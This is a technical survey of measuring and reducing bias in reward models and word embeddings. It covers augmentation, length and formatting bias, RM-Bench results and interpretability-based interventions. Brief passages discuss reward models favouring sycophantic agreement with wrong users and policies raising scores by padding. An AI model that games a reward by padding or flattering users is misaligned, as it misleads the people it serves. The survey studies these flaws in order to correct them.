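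A newer model has the same weakness on some of the questions. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on the test with 22 variants of the prompt. On questions about which of two assumptions would be more harmful, its contextual awareness was always above 0.95, but its difference awareness ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, depending on the prompt. Guessing would give 0.33. On the legal questions, difference awareness ranged only from 0.75 to 0.79.

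The right answers to the value questions are open to dispute. For example, one set asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit particular groups into an occupation, and many people would reject the answer marked correct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the sets whose values they share instead of averaging all eight. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) leaves out the factual questions because a model may fail them simply for lack of knowledge.

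### Length, lists and jargon that help the reader

A penalty on lists or jargon that ignores the prompt would lower the scores of some good answers. A numbered list is the natural format for bookcase assembly instructions, and a pharmacist who asks about a drug interaction probably wants the technical terms.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had some of the information needed to avoid this. When they labelled their data, they recorded whether the user asked for a list and whether the prompt was technical. But they chose pairs to edit according to whether the answers already showed the feature, so the answer with a list could be marked as worse even when the user had asked for one. In their instruction for adding jargon, they even ask for wording that will "better resonate with a technically proficient audience". Each label may still be correct, because the other answer was better to begin with, but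 the answer with added jargon is always marked as worse, even when the user is technically proficient.

Their results for structure and sycophancy suggest overcorrection. Before fine-tuning, the reward models preferred structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often than people did. Fine-tuning lowered both preferences even though neither needed lowering, and disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. However, both rises are small enough to be noise.

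The evidence of overcorrection is better for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often three of the models scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

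| Reward model | Correct answer at normal length | Wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

The older model has the familiar bias towards long answers. The newer ones are biased towards short answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated to remove the preference for long ones. They didn't train versions without that curation, so the cause is uncertain. People might also dislike a 477-word answer to a school maths problem, but they presumably wouldn't prefer a wrong answer to it.

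Fein and colleagues then found and removed the direction in each model's internal state that separates wordy answers from normal ones. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy rose to 75.5% on wordy answers and barely changed on normal ones, so most of its difficulty with wordy answers came from their length.

### Three possible targets

A trainer could aim for a feature to have no effect on the score, for responses with the feature to score higher as often as people prefer them, or for the feature's effect to depend on the prompt.

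Suppose each of 100 prompts has a short answer and a long one that are equally accurate. People prefer the long answer on 40 of the prompts, where they want an explanation, and the short one on the other 60. A reward model that ignores length can only choose at random, so it matches people's preferences on 50 prompts on average. A model that prefers the long answer on 40 prompts picked at random matches them on 52 on average. Only a model that uses the prompt to decide which length to prefer can match them on all 100.

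The first target is counterfactual invariance, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by "debiased" in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. If the reward model already gives full credit for the useful detail in a long answer, the length itself should add nothing to the score. Invariance also prevents a policy from raising its score by padding. But real reward models miss some of the useful detail, and length is a clue to it. Some users also ask for brevity. Fein and colleagues adopt a narrower version, in which length should make no difference between equally correct answers.

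The second target, which Bharadwaj and colleagues use, leaves the decision to people, so the trainer doesn't need a theory of when lists are helpful. But people's preferences can be biased too. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2024 study found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models favored sycophantic answers less often than people did, so a trainer who wanted to match the human rate would have to make the models favor them more often.

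That may be less absurd than it sounds, because the sycophantic test answers were mild. GPT-4o was told to validate the user's perspective but not to "be over the top", and the prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy. Some people may have preferred a friendlier answer.

The human verdicts were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report a 74.1% agreement rate for sycophancy, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. So the judges were unanimous on only 22% of the sycophancy pairs that had a majority, compared with 16% for length and 42% for structure. Three people tossing coins would all agree 25% of the time. The comparison isn't exact because the judges could also vote for a tie, but for length and sycophancy the majority verdict is an unreliable standard for any reward model.

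Sycophancy also shows why the third target is attractive. An answer that agrees with the user should score well if the user is right and badly if the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues tested this on questions that each reward model could answer correctly without a suggestion from the user. AllenAI-Llama-8B favoured agreement 99.6% of the time when the user suggested the right answer, but also 58.3% of the time when the user was wrong. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the figures were 95.9% and 23.7%. Removing one direction from the model's internal state had worked for length, but it could not reduce agreement with wrong users without doing other harm, such as reducing agreement with users who were right.

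Expressions of doubt are a similar case. Fein and colleagues argue that "I'm not entirely sure" should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of a wrong one. The reward models mostly penalised it in both. Removing one direction helped. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it made the effect of hedging depend much more on whether the model could identify the correct answer itself. On a test of general knowledge, the model had scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged one at least 98% of the time, whether or not it could identify the answer. Afterwards it scored the plain version higher 65.4% of the time when it could identify the answer and 33.7% when it could not.

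### Letting the prompt set the weight on length

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model for the third target. They contrast a request to "Explain to me like I'm five", which they think calls for a longer answer, with a question about what gives garlic its spice, which a short answer can settle. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), changes the design of the reward model and needs no edited answers. It computes the score as

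$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x)\,\ell(x, y)$$

where $q$ is a quality score, $\ell$ is a length score, and $w$ is a weight that the model works out from the prompt alone. If an answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.8, it gets 1.4 points under a prompt with a weight of 0.5 and 1.0 points under a prompt with a weight of 0.

To keep the two scores separate, training adds the term

$$|\rho(q, L)| - \rho(\ell, L)$$

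where $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of examples. This term is lowest when quality is uncorrelated with length and the length score tracks it perfectly. Nobody labels prompts by how much length should matter. The model learns the weights from ordinary preference pairs, so if people overvalue length on some kinds of prompt, it can learn that too.

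Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with two methods that suppress length on every prompt. The first balances the training data so that longer answers don't win more often than shorter ones. The second, ODIN, learns separate quality and length scores, as ALBM does, but discards the length score. They trained all three on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to general questions.

| | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer |
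|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Suppressing length everywhere more than doubled the errors on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer, and overall accuracy fell. ALBM almost eliminated the correlation with length without this loss.

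Bu and colleagues labelled the pairs in the last column "length-sensitive" based on which answer won, not on what the prompt asked for. A model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors on these pairs. ALBM's error rates fall between those of the ordinary model and the other two methods, but a model that gave length the same moderate weight for every prompt might do the same. Bu and colleagues didn't test such a model, so the table can't show whether ALBM distinguishes prompts that need long answers from those that don't.

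Bu and colleagues tested this more directly. They took questions from four forums, including ones on baking and legal advice, and varied the lengths of the answers to see how much each reward model's accuracy depended on length. Across the forums, ALBM's dependence on length tracked how strongly people's ratings correlated with length, and it did so more closely than the other models' did. Four forums is a small sample, but we would expect this result if the weights respond to the prompt.

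Policies trained with ALBM wrote answers averaging 228 words or tokens, compared with 261 for those trained with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred ALBM's answers 37% of the time and the ordinary model's 28%; the rest were ties. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges favor long answers more than people do. That bias can't explain why GPT-4o preferred the shorter ALBM answers, but it might partly explain why the policy trained on balanced data, whose answers averaged only 125, did worst of the three.

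ALBM was not consistently more accurate than an ordinary reward model. It was also ahead on a set of multi-turn conversations (65.1% to 63.4%), but behind on technical questions (59.1% to 60.7%) and when built on two other language models. It beat both uniform methods every time.

*CoLD* (2025) found no benefit from the adaptive method in mathematics, where it tested reward models that score each step of a solution. With solutions written by a Llama-3 model, the adaptive method gave 57.6% average accuracy, compared with 57.9% for no treatment and 58.2% for a fixed length penalty. Its solutions were also longer, at 480 tokens compared with 440 for no treatment. *CoLD* was promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one carefully. But the answer length people want probably varies less across maths problems than across general questions, so there may be little for an adaptive weight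 to learn.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adapts its corrections to the dataset instead of the prompt. It prepares a correction for each of several features, such as length, confidence and emoji, then applies the ones for the features that most affect the scores on a new dataset. Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard pairings of *RM-Bench* and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict, a test built from human votes.

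But a feature can have a large effect on the scores because it should. If most prompts in a dataset ask for detailed explanations, length should matter, and this method might reduce its influence anyway. Neither the hard pairings in *RM-Bench* nor Arena-StyleConflict would reveal the mistake. The correct answer in those pairings is always the plainer one, and Arena-StyleConflict keeps only votes in which people preferred the shorter or plainer answer, so a reward model that always chose the plainer answer would do very well on both.

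A test for overcorrection could copy the two-part design of *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. Half of the prompts would call for the feature, such as length, and half would not. Subject experts would sort the prompts before seeing any scores. A reward model that had learned to penalize length regardless of the prompt would pass only the second half.

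## Does augmentation remove a bias or only hide it from the test?

Even a test with both kinds of prompt can detect only the bias that its examples bring out. Fairness researchers learned this from word embeddings. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined two debiasing methods that had sharply reduced gender bias by the standard measure, and found that most of the gender information remained in the embeddings.

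### Words that still group by gender

The standard measure of a word's bias is how far its vector points towards "he" and away from "she":

$$\text{bias}(w) = \vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she})$$

Hard debiasing, the embedding method that Lu and colleagues compared with CDA, sets this number to zero for neutral words such as "nurse". The other method, GN-GloVe, trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in one coordinate, which users can then leave out.

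Both methods change how a word relates to "he" and "she" but hardly change how it relates to other words. Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have length 1 and a similarity of 0.60, and each has a component of −0.3 along the gender direction. That component accounts for only 0.09 of the similarity. If we remove it and rescale the vectors to length 1, the similarity is still 0.56. Neither word is now closer to "she" than to "he", but the two words are still close to each other.

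Gonen and Goldberg tested for this in two ways. First, they took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half leaning male and half female, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. Second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and used it to predict whether each of the other 4,000 had originally leaned male or female. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on either test.

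| | Ordinary embeddings | Hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts original gender | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) warns that a résumé classifier could learn to favour one stereotypically male word and extend that preference to words with similar embeddings, without ever seeing an explicitly gendered word.

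However, 50% is probably the wrong target. The most female-leaning words in these embeddings included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male-leaning included "rookie" and "training_camp". Words about clothing and childbirth would form a different cluster from words about sport even in a language without stereotypes. Hall Maudslay and colleagues make a similar point about "engineer" and "car", which may both lean male but also belong together for reasons unrelated to gender.

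Neither of these methods is CDA, but Hall Maudslay and colleagues, including Gonen, ran versions of both tests on embeddings trained on gender-swapped text. Swapping only word pairs such as "he" and "she" did not solve the problem. Swapping names as well reduced the purity of the clusters by 58% on news text and 39% on Wikipedia. When they gave hard debiasing the same names, purity fell by only 11% and 1%, so the longer word list can't be the main explanation.

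Augmentation broke up the clusters much more than projection did, but a classifier could still find most of the old associations. Its accuracy on Wikipedia after the name swaps was 88.9%. The table gives the same figure for hard debiasing, but the two embeddings came from different text, so the match doesn't mean the methods are equally good.

### Does bias inside a model predict what it does?

The résumé example assumes that associations inside embeddings affect the systems built on them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested that assumption. Their internal measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which starts from how much closer a word $w$ is to one set of words than to another:

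$$s(w, A, B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(\vec{w}, \vec{b})$$

If $A$ contains male words and $B$ female words, WEAT compares this number for, say, career words and family words.

"Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias" used hundreds of trained models to compare WEAT, a measure of bias in word embeddings, with bias in systems that use those embeddings. To get a wide range of bias, the researchers raised it in some embeddings and lowered it in others, either by rebalancing the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart. They then used the embeddings in systems for coreference and for detecting hate speech, and measured the gaps in precision and recall between groups. WEAT had a moderately high correlation with these gaps in a handful of conditions, but in most the correlation was absent or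 negative.

Superficial debiasing can't easily explain this. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues avoided methods like hard debiasing because they expected those to change WEAT without changing anything downstream, and they checked that their own methods rearranged the clusters.

A later reply suggests that part of the mismatch came from measuring different biases. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for coreference, but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even when WEAT was zero, the coreference system's F1 score differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Conversely, *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that an internal measure that had correlated strongly with bias in an application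 no longer did so ($r^2$ = 0.025) when the two were measured on different datasets.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports another such mismatch in its title. Its review of earlier work concludes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a family of context-dependent measurements.

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) compared five techniques for pretrained language models, including CDA, and found that they tended to make the models worse at language. That alone can improve a bias score. On StereoSet, a model that chooses between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical completions at random gets the ideal score of 50. If a model with a score of 60 starts answering half of the items at random, its score falls to 55, even though it has not unlearned any stereotypes. BERT lost more than 11 points of language ability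 with dictionary CDA, so some of the technique's apparent benefit may have come about this way.

### Who wrote the test?

Augmentation can hide a reward model's bias from the test in a way that it can't for embeddings, because the same language model often writes both the training edits and the test edits. Suppose a reward model gives jargon a bonus of 0.5 points. The trainer adds losing answers full of jargon, all written by GPT-4o, and the reward model learns to subtract 0.5 points for phrases that GPT-4o tends to use when asked for jargon. On new test answers from GPT-4o, the penalty cancels the bonus, and the bias seems to be gone. But when an engineer writes an answer full of ordinary jargon, the reward model still adds 0.5 points.

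The main studies differ a lot in how well they guard against this.

| Study | Source of the training edits | Test of the bias | What training and test share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's edits of answers to new questions | The editor and its instructions |
| Kumar and colleagues | Fixed statements such as "I am a woman." | The same statements, and others of the same form | The sentence pattern |
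| Moya and colleagues (hotels) | Invented hotels | Invented hotels with a different correlation | The list of features |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Human votes for much shorter answers | No edits |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | RewardBench examples with a shorter correct answer | No edits |

Bharadwaj and colleagues have the greatest overlap, but their test partly accounts for it because both answers in each pair are GPT-4o rewrites, one with more of the bias and one with less. A reward model that had only learned to penalize GPT-4o's general habits, which both answers share, would not improve on this test. It could still improve by penalizing the particular words GPT-4o uses when told to add jargon. So the large drops in skew for jargon and vagueness show that the reward models learned something about these biases as GPT-4o produces them. The drops don't show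 how the models treat jargon from other writers, and a forced choice between two prepared answers may miss bias that appears in free text.

The last two rows of the table are better evidence that augmentation can generalise beyond its own edits. Kim and colleagues' model only rose to chance on its test, but Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, clearly beat an ordinary reward model. Crome's edits didn't target length as a spurious feature, so it can't have learned to recognise how one editor pads responses.

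### Why an unchanged average says little

Several studies report that a reward model's average on RewardBench stayed about the same after treatment. This shows that the treatment did no great harm, but it is weak evidence about bias. As *RM-Bench* points out, benchmarks built from existing preference data often take the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Strong models tend to write in a recognisable style, so a reward model can score well by preferring that style. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the average hardly moved while skew fell by 8 to 30 points, depending on the bias, and they list the coarseness of RewardBench among their limitations.

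*RM-Bench* was designed to avoid this. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct answer and the wrong one, so the author's style reveals little about which is correct. The errors can be small. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

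Since each answer comes in short, plain and Markdown versions, each prompt gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

- Easy: the correct answer has the more elaborate style (three comparisons).
- Normal: both answers have the same style (three comparisons).
- Hard: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style (three comparisons).

A reward model unaffected by style would score about equally well on all three. The gap between its Easy and Hard scores indicates how much style affects its choices, and its Normal score indicates how well it judges content.

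| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The last two models have almost the same average but opposite biases. BTRM strongly favours the elaborate answer, while SOLAR, a model trained with DPO, somewhat favours the plain one. If Skywork ignored style and scored 74.7% on every split, its Hard score would rise by 28 points but its average by less than 5. *Patterning in Practice* raised the Hard score by 14.2 points and lowered the Easy score by 14.0, while the overall average changed by only 0.4. However, it used the benchmark's own losses to reweight the training data.

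The splits have two limitations. The shortest answers to chat prompts average 40 tokens and the plain detailed ones more than 350, so the short versions must leave out content as well as padding. GPT-4o also made the style changes, so a reward model trained on GPT-4o's edits would again be tested on edits by the same model, though not necessarily with the same instructions.

Still, *RM-Bench* may predict policy performance better than RewardBench does. In a comparison based on four reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the resulting policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Neither correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level.

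### Where style sits inside a reward model

Two studies from 2026 looked for style inside reward models. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to. For example, one responds to the double asterisks that mark bold type.

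They compared 500 pairs of answers that had the same words but differed in Markdown, to find features that became more active with Markdown by a large and consistent amount. Most of the top 100 candidates were in layers 1 to 3 of the 32-layer models. However, the search covered only the first ten layers, because the autoencoders came from the base language model and reproduced the reward models' later layers badly. Formatting could be present in the later layers too.

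Next, they switched off the ten best candidates, out of about 1.3 million features in the ten layers, and ran six reward models on *RM-Bench*. On average, the Hard score rose by 7.3 points, while the Easy score fell by 5.1 and the Normal score by 1.0. These changes are evidence that the reward models were using the features. But almost 30 points of the average 42-point gap between Easy and Hard remained, presumably in part because of length, which the ten features were not meant to capture.

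The table shows what happened with two of the models, including some less successful variations.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, unchanged | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Skywork, ten features off | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Skywork, average Markdown difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |
| Tulu, unchanged | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Tulu, its own ten features off | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
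| Tulu, Skywork's ten features off | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |

In the third row, Sun and colleagues skipped the autoencoder and subtracted the average difference between the formatted and plain answers from the model's internal state. The model then strongly preferred plain answers and lost most of its ability to judge content, even though its Hard score looked excellent on its own.

The last row suggests that two reward models can encode the same feature and use it differently. Features found in Skywork also responded to Markdown in Tulu, but switching them off lowered Tulu's score by about 10 points on the Normal split, where both answers have the same formatting. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu also uses these features to judge how clear or well organised an answer is.

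In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) studied two reward models, GRM and FsfairX. In each, they found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with each of five features: length, paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold type. These neurons were mostly in early layers, except those for shared words in one of the models. The researchers then fixed these neurons at their median activity, so that they no longer responded to the answer. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM and less than 0.1% in FsfairX.

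The effects were small. GRM's Hard score on *RM-Bench* rose from 45.7 to 47.6, and FsfairX's fell from 49.8 to 49.0. When GRM chose the best and worst of several answers to each prompt, the share of choices with more exclamation marks fell from 67.6% to 61.9%, but FsfairX's choices hardly changed. The neurons carried information about style, but fixing them barely changed the scores. Perhaps the models weren't using those neurons much, or other neurons carried the same information.

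A reward model isn't biased just because its early layers represent style. Asterisks and paragraph breaks are in the input, and a language model needs to represent them for many reasons unrelated to reward.

### Encoded or used?

Neither of these studies compared a reward model before and after augmentation, and no one seems to have run a test like Gonen and Goldberg's on an augmented reward model. A researcher could easily do this by training a classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether an answer contains jargon, then checking whether the classifier's accuracy drops after CDA.

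I would expect it to stay high, and a defender of CDA has a good reply to that.

 The final layer of a reward model turns the internal state $h$ into a score by multiplying it by a fixed list of weights:

$$r = w \cdot h$$

Suppose $h$ has just two parts, one for accuracy and one for jargon, and the score weights them 1 and 0. A classifier can read off the jargon perfectly, but jargon has no effect on the score. Such unused information matters less in a reward model than in word embeddings. Systems built on embeddings can pick up whatever the embeddings contain, but a policy in training receives only the reward model's score.

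The reply is weaker if someone trains the reward model further, because the model can easily start using a feature it still encodes. Webster and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought back some of the gender correlation in a BERT model treated with CDA. The feature may also have no effect on scores for the test prompts but a large effect on scores for others.

To separate the two cases, a researcher has to change the feature inside the model and see whether the score moves. Shinoda and colleagues supply a suitable way to write this down. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two answers to the same prompt, $m(x)$ the activity of the neurons that encode the feature, and $m^*$ a fixed value such as the median. Then

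$$\text{total effect} = r(x_1, m(x_1)) - r(x_2, m(x_2))$$

$$\text{controlled direct effect} = r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

Suppose an answer with jargon scores 2.0 and a plain one scores 1.2, and the scores become 1.5 and 1.4 when the neurons are held fixed. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1, so 0.7 points of the original gap depended on those neurons.

The researcher would repeat this after CDA, using answers that people or a different language model had written. If the reward model does well on the original test edits, there are three main possibilities:

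| Can a classifier find the feature? | Does fixing it change the gap on independent answers? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | CDA removed the feature |
| Yes | No | The feature is encoded but unused |
| Yes | Yes | The model still uses the feature, and the original test missed it |

The middle row needs the most care, because the gap could also stay the same if other neurons carry the same information. It helps to run the procedure first on the untreated model, where the bias is known to exist. If fixing the neurons doesn't shrink the gap there, the researcher has picked the wrong neurons or too few of them. An intervention that damages the whole model will also change the gap, so it also helps to fix an equal number of randomly chosen neurons and to check accuracy on pairs with matching style.

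## Does reducing one bias increase another?

Even if CDA stops a reward model from using a feature, the model still has to predict the training labels, and it may start predicting them from something else. The bias can then move to a related feature that nobody edited, a group of people that nobody measured, or a different kind of task.

### When a related feature takes over

Suppose that longer answers also tend to contain more lists. In the linear model from the discussion of ties, let length and lists both have a second moment of 1 and a cross moment of 0.6. On average, chosen answers lead by 0.10 in length and 0.06 in lists. Accuracy is unrelated to either, so we can leave it out. With $\beta$ at 1, the weights satisfy

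$$\theta_{\text{len}} + 0.6\,\theta_{\text{list}} = 0.20 \qquad\qquad 0.6\,\theta_{\text{len}} + \theta_{\text{list}} = 0.12$$

The solution puts a weight of 0.20 on length and none on lists. Chosen answers contain more lists, but only as many as their extra length predicts.

Now the trainer adds ties whose answers differ in length but not in their use of lists. The table's last column gives the average squared contribution of both features to the score gap.

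| Training data | Weight on length | Weight on lists | Reliance on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.200 | 0 | 0.040 |
| One length tie per ordinary pair | 0.078 | 0.073 | 0.018 |
| Limit of ever more length ties | 0 | 0.120 | 0.014 |
| One length tie and one list tie per ordinary pair | 0.090 | 0.033 | 0.013 |

With enough length ties, the model ignores length but starts using lists as a substitute, a bias it didn't have before. This happens even though the edits in this example are perfect, and a test for length bias would show complete success. Overall reliance on the two features falls by almost two thirds, so the treatment does more good than harm.

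Fein and colleagues suspect that this happens in real preference data, because spurious features there correlate with each other and with quality. Correcting for one feature may then redirect the bias instead of removing it.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found what looks like a real case of one bias increasing as others were reduced. They took answers with a particular format, such as bold type, made copies without it, and counted how often a reward model preferred the formatted version. A model with no bias for or against the format would do so 50% of the time. The reward models they tested included FsfairX and OffsetBias, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning FsfairX on data meant to reduce several biases, though not format bias.

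| Format | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Emoji | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Links | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 59.5% | 30.5% |

Four of the six rates moved closer to 50%, though the change for links is too small to mean much. The preference for lists grew by 15.5 points, and a mild preference for an affirmative tone became a stronger preference against it. With 200 pairs for each format, either change is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison doesn't include a version of FsfairX fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary data, so the debiasing may not have caused these changes.

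Very little data is enough to create a format bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with lists from a training set and then added pairs in which only the winner had a list. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, about 100 pairs at most, the preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. For bold type, 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. Sets of edited pairs are often larger than this, so a language model that happens to add lists while improving the winning answers could introduce a new bias. Using a language model to choose the winners carries a similar risk, since GPT-4 preferred all six formats, at rates between 76% and 90%.

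### Worse results without more bias

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) reported the same problem in image classifiers, where reducing reliance on one misleading clue could increase reliance on another. In its test images of cars, the background and another object in the scene are both misleading clues to the type of car. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), points out that the usual tests only confirm that a model avoids the shortcuts people already know about.

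However, results on a second clue can get worse even if the model doesn't rely on it any more than before. Alavi (2026) proves this in *Peel, Don't Whack* for a linear model in which the clues are connected to each other only through the label. If the edits make one clue uninformative, the weights on the other clues don't change, but some predictions become wrong because the unused clue had been cancelling out the others.

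Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 points for accuracy, 1.0 for length, 1.2 for lists and 1.2 for jargon. A correct answer is longer than an incorrect one, but the incorrect one has lists and jargon. The correct answer wins by 2.0 + 1.0 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.6 points. After the trainer removes the length bonus, the correct answer loses by 0.4. A test of lists and jargon would now show more errors, although the bonuses for both have not changed.

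The worst case has improved, though. When the wrong answer is also longer, the correct answer now loses by 0.4 points instead of 1.4. In Alavi's model, covering another clue with the edits never lowers worst-case accuracy. The edits don't have to cover every clue, because the reward model gets every case right once an answer's accuracy outweighs all the remaining clues combined. In this example, removing any two of the three bonuses would be enough.

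The side effect is also smaller when unedited examples stay in the training data, as they usually do in CDA. In simulations, 98.4% of the predicted declines occurred when Alavi edited every training example, and 35% occurred when Alavi edited half of them.

### Groups that nobody measured

A model can treat two groups equally on average and still be unfair to some of their members. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They showed that meeting a fairness constraint for each of several groups doesn't guarantee fairness to people who belong to more than one. Imagine a reward model that gives these bonuses to answers with two statements about the writer:

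| | "I am black." | "I am white." |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | 0 | 1 |
| "I am a man." | 1 | 0 |

If all four combinations of race and gender are equally common, women, men, black writers and white writers all get an average bonus of 0.5. Comparing averages by gender or by race therefore shows no difference, even though black women and white men get one point less than everyone else.

Swapping only the gender statement would reveal the problem, because every score changes by 1 point. But scores rise for black writers and fall for white ones, so the tester has to average the absolute values of the changes.

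In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) looked for effects on other groups. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a bad teacher. Half of the questions give enough information to answer. In the other half, the correct choice is an option such as "Not answerable".

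Three language models were trained with DPO on 3,847 gender questions, then tested on gender and nine other attributes. Across answerable and unanswerable questions combined, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model. But accuracy on unanswerable questions about physical appearance fell in all three models (p < 0.001), and one model, Llama 3.1 8B, also got worse on those about sexual orientation and disability.

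The result for physical appearance is too consistent to be chance. The result for disability is weaker (p < 0.05), and with 27 comparisons on untargeted attributes, we would expect one or two results at that level by chance.

Still, a model can answer an unanswerable question wrongly without being prejudiced. The training also made the models better at questions with enough information, by 26.4% on average for one model and 5.5% for another, so they may just have become more likely to pick a person. If they pick the stereotyped person and the other one equally often, they have become less cautious without becoming more biased. Accuracy alone can't show whether the wrong answers come from prejudice or from a greater tendency to pick someone.

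A larger study has a similar difficulty. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing methods to ten language models. None of the methods was CDA. Two of them subtract a bias direction from the model's internal state, one edits its weights, and one adds an instruction to the prompt. Each run targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and the researchers then tested all four with StereoSet. Their main measure combines the benchmark's language score $L$ and stereotype score $S$:

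$$\text{combined score} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\, 100 - S)}{50}$$

The combined score improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of the 160 runs. It got significantly worse on the untargeted biases in 31.5% of the 480 checks.

The combined score can fall without any increase in bias. If a model's stereotype score stays at 60 while its language score falls from 90 to 85, the combined score falls from 72 to 68. General damage to the model's language ability may explain much of the result. Targeting race lowered the score on profession by 3.20 points on average, and targeting profession itself lowered it by 3.16. If bias were moving from race to profession, targeting profession should not have lowered that score by almost as much.

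The stereotype score on its own is better evidence. In many runs, it improved for the targeted bias while stereotyping increased for other biases. But the test has only 78 items on religion, so one changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points.

### Damage on another kind of task

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) found that methods for making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minority groups. It traced this to the methods exploiting spurious correlations in the toxicity data.

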